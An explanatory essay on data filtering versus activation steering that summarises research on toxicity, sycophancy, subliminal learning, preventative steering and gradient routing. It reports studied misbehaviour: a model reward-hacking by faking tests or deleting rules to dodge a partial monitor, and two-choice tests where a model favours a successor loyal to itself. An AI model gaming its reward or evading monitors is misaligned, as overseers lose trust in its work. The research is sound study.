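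The team suggested that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against tendencies. A detailed fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, so a model that never trains on them has no other way to learn it. A tendency such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, so the model can learn it from a great deal of ordinary text. The model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

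Rathi and Radford give a more specific reason why refusal training could work after filtering medicine but not after filtering toxicity. Unfamiliar words were enough for the model to recognize a medical question. But a model trained without toxic documents has still seen nearly all the words used in insults, because they also appear in harmless text. To recognize an insult, it has to judge how the speaker uses those words, which is harder.

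The hypothesis is plausible, but it was proposed as speculation. It rests on comparing separate studies with different model sizes, filters and tests, so the kind of target may not be the only cause of the different results. Filtering can also reduce a tendency, since the strictest C4 filter lowered toxic output from 84.6 to 55.0. The hypothesis therefore fits better with whether a model will keep refusing under pressure than with how often an untuned model writes something toxic.

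*Anatomy of Post-Training* compares the methods under more closely matched conditions. The researchers planted five traits in the training data, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, and tried to keep the model from learning them. They filtered individual tokens, because removing whole examples would have taken out everything they had planted. Token filtering was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than steering during training or adding a prompt that accounted for the trait. This supports the hypothesis for token filters, but a developer who could identify every affected example would have eliminated the traits by removing those examples.

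### Removing text about AI

If a tendency comes from many kinds of text, removing one subject shouldn't change it much. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by examining whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power makes it more likely to act that way.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* for comparison. For the filtered version, they used a list of terms to find general discussion of AI and negative descriptions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. Removing this material cut the main pretraining data by 9.3 per cent, so they repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

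Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the text and included news articles, research papers and fiction. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, while in the other's they considered the bad option and chose the good one.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model had to design its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. There were 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, each with thousands of invented documents to match it. Another 1,503 questions were based on textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

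| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering changed the tendency by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which is strong evidence that filtering can affect tendencies. But adding good examples worked much better, and doing both gave about the same result as adding examples alone. The filtered model was trained on few examples of AI in high-stakes situations, so it may not have learned what a good choice looks like.

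The fall from 40 to 6 on the textbook questions matters more than the fall on the article questions. The invented documents covered the same situations as the article questions, so a model could do well on the article questions by repeating the AI's choices from those documents, which it couldn't do on the textbook questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format, so the model may have learned a general rule about which answer sounds like a well-behaved AI.

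A model that chose at random would score 50, so the unfiltered model's score of 45 is hard to interpret. The model may have had no clear preference on many of the questions. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised its score only to 51, which is also close to chance, and did not change its score on the textbook questions.

The effect of the good examples lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which were the same for all four models. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the good examples.

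The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was worse than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the same effect as in the 4chan experiment, where toxic data made toxicity easier to remove later. However, adding such documents at a later stage increased bad behavior, and the increase persisted after fine-tuning.

Good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in about the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After fine-tuning, a model trained this way made the bad choice 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore apply this method to an existing base model, while a pretraining filter has to be in place from the start.

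The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47. Filtering alone lowered it to 48. Each full training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

They also acknowledge that a model's answer to a two-choice question shows what it is inclined to choose, not what it would do over a long task with real tools. And good examples failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in many other situations.

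Text about AI is easier to filter than most sources of a tendency, because a list of terms can find most of it. Flattery has no distinctive vocabulary, so a developer would have to remove polite emails, product reviews and supportive advice, and would lose much of the text that teaches a model to be considerate. The contrast between knowledge and tendency may therefore partly reflect how easily a filter can find the relevant text.

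### A trait that passes through the filter

In an extreme case, a model can pick up a tendency from text that shows no visible trace of it. Researchers first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and when it fails.

The experiment starts with a "teacher" model instructed to love cats. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

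No filter based on meaning can catch this, because the numbers don't mean anything related to cats. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that learns to imitate those choices can also become more likely to name the animal. One explanation is that the tokens are linked inside the model, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely.

A different kind of filter can stop the effect. Nief and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared the teacher and student models' predictions to find the tokens on which they disagreed. Masking those tokens during fine-tuning made the effect disappear. This method requires access to both models, and someone has to suspect a problem first.

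The effect also turned out to be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student with LoRA. The rank of a LoRA update limits how many independent directions it can use. Before training, a Qwen model with seven billion weights named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, this changed with the rank:

| Rank of the update | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
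|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" answers | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

The best LoRA rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and the effect never appeared for dolphins. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

The effect also depended on the surrounding prompt. The student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, "wolf" answers fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when the researchers left that instruction out of the test. Applying the update only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, but applying it everywhere except that word did not.

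The researchers think the word acts as a switch, making early layers add vectors to the residual stream that carry the preference. If so, the fine-tuning has produced something like a stored steering vector that works only when that word is present. At ranks below 64, a single main direction in the update accounted for most of the effect.

The finding still matters to developers because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, and companies often use the same opening instruction in training and in use. But the experiments tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, using data from a deliberately instructed teacher model, so they don't show that toxicity would pass through a filter on ordinary web text in the same way.

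For some models, the evidence also doesn't establish that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. The original experiments found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service changes the weights, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on models with public weights. Among those, the effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1.

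## Can steering and the choice of training data be combined?

Several methods combine steering with data filtering, mostly by using activations to influence what a model learns. Filtering alone removes only the text that the filter detects, and a developer who only steers a finished model has to do so every time it runs.

| Method | What the developer changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Steering during fine-tuning | The activations, and through them what the weights learn; the data stay the same | During training only |
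| Choosing data with a direction | The data; the developer only reads the activations | Before training |
| Writing data with a steered model | The activations of the model that writes, and so the data for another model | Before training |
| Gradient routing | Which weights each example can alter | During training, with a deletion afterwards |

### Adding a trait to keep the model from learning it

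Suppose the developer has to fine-tune a model on useful answers that also flatter the user. In preventative steering, the developer adds the flattery direction to the activations throughout training and stops adding it when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that because the direction is already present, the model no longer needs to shift along it to fit the data.

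For example, suppose a single number measures the position of the activations along the direction. The model starts at 1, and fitting the training answers requires 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activations reach 5. If the developer adds 4 during training, the activations are already at 5, so training does not change the weights to move them along the direction, and the model is back at 1 once the addition is removed. If the developer adds only 3, the weights change to supply the remaining 1, and the finished model is at 2. If the developer adds 6, the weights change to lower the activations by 2, and the finished model is at −1, below where it started.

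A real model can fit flattering answers in other ways, such as by changing how later layers respond, so some of the trait may still get into the weights. But the example implies that steering while training on harmless data should push a trait below its starting level. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found this in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary medical answers, and separately on its own answers, while adding vectors for sycophancy or hallucination. Both traits fell from their usual levels to about zero, and its MMLU score hardly changed.

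The main experiment used data that a filter couldn't fix. The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 different conversations. Teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more, because its earlier training supports neither new facts nor invented ones, so it can't tell them apart. Removing the examples to prevent this would also remove the facts.

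The model got about 6 per cent of the new facts right before fine-tuning and 93 per cent afterwards. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent and the MMLU score dropped substantially. Adding the vector during training instead reduced hallucination by the same amount, with 79 per cent accuracy on the new facts and no drop in the MMLU score.

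Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the models still refused harmful requests, which these tests had left out. They fine-tuned three models on answers that displayed either hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. The table gives percentages, and harmful compliance is the share of requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, that the model went along with.

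| Model | Trait | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Trait left at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

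Without steering, fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89 and 100 per cent. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths for any one model and trait, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the change.

The change was an improvement, but the hallucination data had probably caused the problem. The smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned without steering, complied with 72 per cent of harmful requests if it had trained on hallucinations and 20 per cent if it had trained on sycophancy. Tang and colleagues think much of the improvement may come from counteracting that damage. A model that learns to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer may also become more willing to answer requests it should refuse, and the hallucination vector may contain some of that general willingness.

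The sycophancy results are harder to interpret because the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the larger Qwen model, harmful compliance didn't change on HarmBench, fell from 67 to 61 on a second test and rose from 42 to 59 on a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be due to chance. The large drops with the hallucination vector are more convincing because they appeared in all three models.

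At a steering strength of 1.25, hallucination was still above 96 per cent in every model that Tang and colleagues tested, although the same strength had been enough for Chen and Arditi to bring it back to normal. Tang and colleagues steered one layer rather than all of them, and their training answers were full of hallucinations, whereas Chen and Arditi's mostly involved unfamiliar facts. Preventative steering may work much better when the trait is a by-product of the training data than when it is the main thing the model learns from them.

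Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, removes unwanted directions during training, whereas preventative steering adds them. It is meant for cases where the developer can't change the data. At the chosen layer, training uses *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* in place of *h*, so the layers above receive the same input wherever *h* lies along *v*. Moving *h* along *v* therefore can't lower the loss, and the model has to find another way to fit the answers. This is useful if the model can, for example, learn the medical content of an answer without its tone. If the trait is the only thing the answers have in common, later layers may rebuild it.

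### Using a direction to choose the examples

A developer who is free to change the data can use the same direction to find the examples that would push the model towards a trait, and remove or rewrite them before training. How strongly an example displays the trait is not quite the right measure, because the model may already answer that way. A better one compares the example with the model's own answer to the same prompt:

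push = (mean *h* on the training answer − mean *h* on the model's own answer)·*v*

Suppose a user shares a poem. The training answer lies at 3 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer at 2.5, so the push is 0.5. Another user asks the model to check a sum. The training answer lies at 1 and the model's own answer at −2, so the push is 3. Training on the answer about the sum would change the model more, even though a reader would say the answer about the poem is more flattering. By this measure, a training set made of the model's own answers has an average push of zero, which fits Chen and Arditi's use of such a set as data that shouldn't shift the model.

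A text classifier or a language-model judge uses only the text, so its rating is the same whichever model will be trained on that text. This is a weakness when the effect of the data depends on the model, as it did with the number sequences that passed on a preference for cats. But a developer can specify exactly what a judge should count as flattery, while a direction may also pick up a cheerful tone, as the sycophancy direction for Olmo 3 may have done.

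Directions can also be inaccurate. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish sentences written by people from the same sentences machine-translated into another language and back. At the best layers, it was right about 75 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A filter built on that classifier would misjudge about one sentence in four. The autoencoder features that Rathi and Radford used to label medical words worked much better, but unlike flattery, medicine has its own vocabulary.

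The developer runs the model on each example and has it write one answer for comparison. This is manageable for fine-tuning data but would take far too much compute for trillions of tokens of web text. Because the scores contain errors, it makes more sense to use them to decide which examples a person or a judge should read than to delete examples automatically.

### Training data written by a steered model

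Steering can also supply examples that are hard to find. Training a detector for hallucinations or sycophancy requires many bad answers, and well-behaved models produce few of them. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model towards four faults: sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and unfaithfulness, which here means contradicting or going beyond a document in the prompt. They made each steering vector from 128 pairs of examples. They then replaced the real bad answers in a detector's training set with steered ones, fine-tuned a second model on that set and tested it on real answers. For comparison, they trained other detectors on bad answers obtained by prompting.

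They tried 28 combinations of vector and strength for each fault. The steered data gave a better detector than the prompted data in 19 of the 28 for unfaithfulness, 8 for sycophancy, 2 for hallucination and none for toxicity. The paper counts this as a win for steering on three of the four faults, because the best steered set beat the prompted set on each of those three. But that compares the best of 28 attempts with a single attempt, so the two wins for hallucination could easily be luck. The 19 wins for unfaithfulness are much stronger evidence. Counting a further test that steered one layer at a time, the steered data gave the better detector in 41 of 136 cases overall.

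The strongest steering didn't produce the best training data. As steering strength increased, a judging model found more of the intended fault in the answers, but the answers became less coherent and, in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, more alike. A detector trained on a thousand similar answers learns to spot only that kind. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the training sets in which the judge found more of the fault tended to produce worse detectors (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57).

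Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend using a harmonic mean to choose the steering strength, as AxBench does, but one that combines scores for the fault, coherence and diversity. In the main experiment, this mean predicted the detector's quality only moderately well, with correlations no higher than 0.49. It predicted quality better in the smaller test with one steered layer, where the correlations were 0.62 to 0.65.

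Steering doesn't always reduce variety, however. Cegin and colleagues steered four models as they wrote short texts in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese, and used the texts to train small classifiers for sentiment and topic. To make the writing more natural, they used a vector made from the same pairs of original and translated sentences. When the prompt contained no examples, the steered texts were generally more varied than the unsteered ones. This result may differ from that of Deshpande and colleagues because steering a model to be sycophantic limits what it can write about, while steering it to sound more like a person does not. The two papers also measured different things, since Deshpande and colleagues tracked how variety changed as steering got stronger.

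Adding this vector at an early layer, with no examples in the prompt, improved the classifiers in 43 of 44 combinations of language and model. The average gain per model ranged from 2.3 to 4.6 F1 points. Fewer than half of the improvements were statistically significant, and the researchers had picked the best steering strength for each case using a separate set of labelled examples. With one fixed strength for each model, 35 of the 44 combinations improved. Languages with little labelled text may not have the examples needed to tune the strength, so the lower figure is more realistic.

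In all of these experiments, the model trained on the data runs without steering. This is convenient, but any side effects of the steering direction end up in the dataset, so a developer can't undo them later by setting α to zero.

### Training weights that the developer will delete

Preventative steering adds a vector for a trait during training, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Gradient routing similarly confines what the model learns from chosen data to particular weights, which can then be removed. Shilov and colleagues use a form of gradient routing to direct what the model learns from flagged text into reserved weights, which the developer later deletes.

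In the earlier training-step example, filtering out one of three tokens made a weight fall by 0.1 instead of 0.5. With gradient routing, the developer keeps that token but flags it. An ordinary weight still falls by only 0.1, while a reserved weight with the same gradients falls by 0.5 and is later removed.

The advantage of this method over filtering is that it also handles text that nobody flagged. If every label were correct, it would just be a more complicated way of filtering. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on web text and routed the word "California" to one number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once the reserved part of the model has learned features that help predict text on a subject, it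 also helps predict unflagged text on that subject, so the other weights have less error to correct.

This experiment linked steering unusually closely to the choice of training data. The researchers could make the model write about California by increasing that one number. They didn't have to search for a direction, because they had decided before training where it would be.

They also tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a model trained on children's stories. When all the forest and tree stories were labeled, removal by filtering best survived retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

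The version that Shilov and colleagues published in 2025 reduces that damage. In this version, text that is certainly on the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights. Some of the text that is certainly harmless trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network. In their test with Spanish stories, 144 million Spanish tokens were not flagged, but the finished model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of that amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them. The leakage shrank as the models grew, although the largest model in this test had only 64 million weights.

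Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea further with GRAM, the method with a removable compartment for each subject. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For each subject, they measured the model's loss and calculated what fraction of its training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. When every document had a label, GRAM and filtering removed about the same amount of knowledge. When half the labels were missing, this fraction for removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. A lower fraction means that the model knows less about the subject.

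GRAM also lets a developer adjust the effect of training data with something like a steering strength. The developer can multiply a compartment's output by any number between zero and one. As that number increases, the model's ability in the compartment's subject rises gradually to its normal level, while its general ability stays the same. The results held in models with up to five billion weights, but the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once and measured loss rather than answers to questions. They also don't know whether fine-tuning a model into an assistant would make the compartments less separate.

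All of these experiments removed knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a tendency, reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward in reinforcement learning. Their Qwen model, with eight billion weights, had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit its solution with a program that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that it may use each number only once, or swapping in an easier problem. An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

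When the researchers penalised the answers that the monitor caught, the model stopped using fake tests and learned to delete the rule instead, in about 26 per cent of its answers. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With gradient routing, the monitor did not affect the reward and only determined which weights an answer could change. The model cheated in up to 38 per cent of its answers during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the reserved weights, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they trained and deleted the same extra weights without using the monitor, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so the improvement depended on the routing.

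They also tested preventative steering, using a vector made by contrasting answers in which the model cheated with answers in which it didn't. This reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems than with gradient routing. The difference may arise because a fixed vector reflects only what the developer knew about cheating before training, while the weights reserved in gradient routing can keep learning as the model finds new ways to cheat. However, results from one task are weak evidence that either method is better in general.

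Gradient routing requires more work from the developer, however. It needs a monitor that catches at least some of the bad behaviour. Ward and colleagues also had to train the model on a second set of programming problems, where cheating was impossible, so that it would work with only the remaining weights.

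## How can the difference be explained accurately?

Data filtering changes the text a model learns from, while feature steering changes what a trained model computes while it answers. A full explanation should also answer the questions in this table.

| Question | Feature steering | Data filtering | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer change? | The activations | The training data, and through them the weights | Steering alters a computation, while filtering alters what the model learns. |
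| When? | While the model reads a prompt and writes an answer | Before the training stage that would have used the text | Deleting a document after training doesn't remove its influence. |
| Must the developer train the model again? | No | Yes, from the stage that uses the filtered data | Only training can give the model weights that reflect the new data. |
| Can the developer adjust the change or switch it off? | Yes, for each request | Only by training again | The steering strength is a separate setting, but the effect of a filter is spread through the weights. |
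| Who can do it? | Anyone who can alter the activations of a running model | Whoever trains the model | A user who can only type prompts can't do either. |
| Does it alter what the model knows or what it expresses? | What it expresses | What it knows, if the filter catches nearly all the relevant text; tendencies less predictably | A steered model keeps the weights that hold its knowledge. |
| What would show that it worked? | A comparison of one model with and without steering | A comparison of two models trained alike, one on filtered data | Each comparison changes only the thing the developer wants to test. |

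These are the answers for the usual form of each method. A developer who steers a model during training changes its weights too.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* draws a similar contrast between shaping a model's personality through the data fed to it and modifying its inner workings while it runs. Its example of the data approach is curated fine-tuning, which adds chosen examples, whereas filtering removes text.

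### Making a model flatter its users less

A developer who wants less flattery has to decide what counts as flattery. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to separate praise from false agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A model can therefore call a weak business plan brilliant without agreeing with any false factual claim.

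The distinction between praise and agreement affects which direction a developer should subtract. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for agreement, and that steering along one barely changed the other behaviour. Yang and colleagues subtracted a direction from Olmo 3 that they derived from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, each in two versions that differed only in whether the answer agreed with the user. A developer who used that direction would have to check separately whether the model had also stopped praising users.

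The developer then subtracts the chosen direction at every token while the finished model runs, at a strength that can differ between conversations. Counting flattering answers with and without steering is not a sufficient test, because a model that disagreed with everything would pass. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tested Llama 3 8B on both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user said in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another the opposite. A model that agrees both times is deferring to the user, while one that agrees only once may have an opinion.

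On the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89 per cent. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 20 per cent. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model almost never agreed with those before steering. At twice the steering strength, many answers became unusable.

Buchan made the vector by subtracting average activations for agreement from those for disagreement, so it unsurprisingly discouraged agreement in general. The model represented deferential and factual agreement differently at layer 8, where Buchan steered, but the vector overlapped equally with both. Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success with a vector that contrasted false agreement with other answers, including correct agreement. They also found that the layer matters. The directions for false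 and correct agreement were nearly identical in the early layers of their Qwen model, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine had fallen to 0.07 by layer 25.

The studies used different models, so it isn't clear whether the choice of examples or layer made the difference. Steering at a later layer may not help, since Buchan found that steering at layer 24 did almost nothing. Vennemeyer and colleagues also worked mainly with simple sums and facts, where false agreement is easy to identify. For business plans or personal advice, a developer may struggle to collect clean examples of each kind of agreement.

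Vectors made for another purpose may also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge, which can be made without examples of sycophancy. The selected roles reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-made vector in Gemma and 98 per cent as much in Qwen. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors in a small test of 16 factual questions, but the steering strength still needed tuning for each task.

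The developer should also read individual answers rather than rely on the average. When Yang and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy direction from SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, the average score fell from 23.0 to 16.8, but 3 of the 20 answers became more sycophantic. The usual checks on fluency, general ability and other behaviour also apply.

A user of the steered model might notice that it backs down less often in an argument. If the developer had used a vector like Buchan's, the user might also notice that it confirms true statements less readily. The user couldn't tell from the answers that steering was responsible. Someone who downloaded the weights and ran them without the vector would get the original, more flattering model.

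### Removing the flattering answers instead

Another developer removes flattering answers from the supervised fine-tuning data, then fine-tunes the base model on what remains. This costs much less than repeating pretraining, but it requires the base model and the fine-tuning data. Everyone who uses the finished model gets the same change, and the developer can't reduce it for a single conversation.

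To test the filter, the developer should fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the same data, but with answers removed at random, as many as the filter removed. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the smaller training set. The developer should then run the same tests on both models for praise, false agreement and correct agreement. The developer should also check whether the filtered model has become less considerate, because a filter that detects warm language could remove good advice along with the flattery.

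Even a successful filter may not be enough, because the base model already tends to side with the user and later training can add more flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 by having the user object after the model answered factual questions correctly. The share of answers that changed from right to wrong rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after preference training with DPO.

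The DPO data contained no visible cause. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. A judging model found agreement with the user in 5.9 per cent of the preferred answers and 6.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs seems to have moved Olmo 3 towards the large model's habits, including one that the answers didn't show. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

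They then tried to filter out the examples responsible. They computed the direction in which DPO had changed the model's activations, and removed the examples whose preferred and rejected answers differed most along it. Removing 60,000 examples didn't reduce the problem. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen examples was enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70 per cent of the data and see no improvement.

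The size of the rise depends on the test. Using mathematical and medical questions and increasingly forceful objections, Yang and colleagues found that DPO increased false agreement in Olmo 3 by only 3.3 points. After SFT, the model already gave in to these objections most of the time, which left less room for an increase. For Tülu 3, a related model with different preference data, both studies found a slight fall after DPO. Other developers therefore shouldn't assume that DPO will make their model more flattering, but they need to repeat their tests after it.

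The remaining SFT answers could carry a similar risk if a flattering model wrote them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a model that learned a preference for dolphins from another model's paraphrases, which had passed strict checks for faithfulness. The preference rose by about 18 percentage points even when the text contradicted it. So far, the evidence for this effect in natural language comes only from pairs of the same model, so a developer who uses another company's model to write answers may not face it. More elaborate filters may not help, since *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that filtering out the examples a trait is traced to doesn't reliably remove the trait. Testing the model that writes the answers is a more promising check than reading the answers.

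A user of a successfully filtered model would see fewer compliments and firmer disagreement, much as with a steered model. The two developers' models could even give the same answer to the same question. The difference would appear when someone ran the models elsewhere, because the filter's effect is in the weights and goes with them.

### Removing medical facts

The two methods' results differ more when the target is knowledge. If the developer wants a model that knows no medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, the filter has to cover the pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning set. The table compares a model trained this way with an ordinary model steered away from medicine. The steering entries follow from how the method works, not from an experiment on medicine.

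| Situation | Steered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks about a disease | It may avoid the subject or answer badly, but the facts are still in its weights | It doesn't have most of the facts |
| Someone runs the model without the steering vector | It can answer medical questions again | Nothing changes, because there was no vector |
| Someone wants to restore the knowledge | They switch off the steering | They have to train the model on medical text |
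| A user pastes in a medical leaflet | Steering may interfere with reading it, because it acts on the concept wherever it comes from | The model can probably use the leaflet |

A low score on a medical exam isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Strong steering can lower a model's score almost to chance while leaving its knowledge intact. The model's developer can show this by switching off the steering and repeating the exam.

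The developer needs to compare the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered text, and to test nearby subjects such as biology. Further training on medical text then shows how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge, which includes finding good text as well as paying for computation. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than $200,000 to create WMDP, the collection of papers and test questions on hazardous subjects that it used.

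The developer should also repeat the exam with the relevant text in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use biology they hadn't learned when the prompt supplied it. Rathi and Radford gave their models no reference text in the medical tests, and their strictest method replaced each medical word with a placeholder during training. A model trained that way might be worse at interpreting a leaflet full of drug names than a model whose developer removed only whole documents.

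Users of a filtered model may not realise that anything is missing. One of Rathi and Radford's models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another answer said that a red eye can be caused by factors "such as a red eye". The second answer is obviously useless, but a reader without medical training might believe the first. A developer would need to train such a model to refuse medical questions, or warn users that it can't answer them.

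### Common confusions

The word "filter" causes confusion because it can mean removing documents from training data or checking the inputs and outputs of a running model. *Deep Ignorance* uses it both ways. An output filter can block an answer about a virus, but the model still has the knowledge that produced it. Writers can avoid the confusion by saying "training-data filtering" and "answer screening".

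People also mistake steering for a hidden prompt. When Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, it explained that it hadn't asked the model to play a part or attached extra text to users' messages. Steering changes the numbers the model computes from its input, whereas a hidden prompt adds text to the input. A steered model therefore has no added instruction to quote.

In the same announcement, Anthropic distinguished steering from fine-tuning on extra data, but the word "weight" can blur that distinction. Willison wrote that Anthropic could "boost the weight of those features" while the model ran, using the word to mean emphasis. A reader who knows that a model's learned numbers are called weights might think Anthropic had retrained Claude. "Boost the activation of those features" would be clearer.

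"Steer" also has a loose sense. Rathi and Radford write of steering a model when they mean teaching it to refuse dangerous requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the weights. Their meaning is clear in context, but they go on to say that further training easily undoes this kind of steering, and a reader could mistake that for a finding about activation steering. Undoing activation steering takes no training, because leaving out the vector is enough.

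Another mistake is to treat suppressing a feature as deleting knowledge. Even fine-tuning often leaves knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* opens with a passage from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can restore the abilities it hides. Steering leaves even more intact, because it doesn't change the weights at all. If a steered model stops mentioning a disease, that isn't evidence that its knowledge of the disease is gone.

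A filtered model can often still discuss the missing subject when given a document about it. Filtering can still be useful, though. *Deep Ignorance* notes that when a search tool can find the information, a person could usually have looked it up directly, so the model adds only limited help.

### Two short accounts

The following account is written for a general reader and contains six faults, marked with letters.

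> Data filtering checks a chatbot's answers and blocks the harmful ones (a). A filtered chatbot can't discuss a forbidden subject even if you show it a textbook (b). Feature steering goes further. Engineers retrain the chatbot (c) to erase a concept such as flattery from its memory (d). Because they change only that one concept, the rest of its behaviour stays the same (e). The change is permanent (f).

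| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| (a) | This describes answer screening. Data filtering removes text before the model learns from it. |
| (b) | A filtered model can often use information in its prompt. |
| (c) | Steering changes activations while the model runs, without retraining it. |
| (d) | The model keeps what it learned, including how to flatter. |
| (e) | Changing one direction can affect other behaviour, such as agreement with true statements. |
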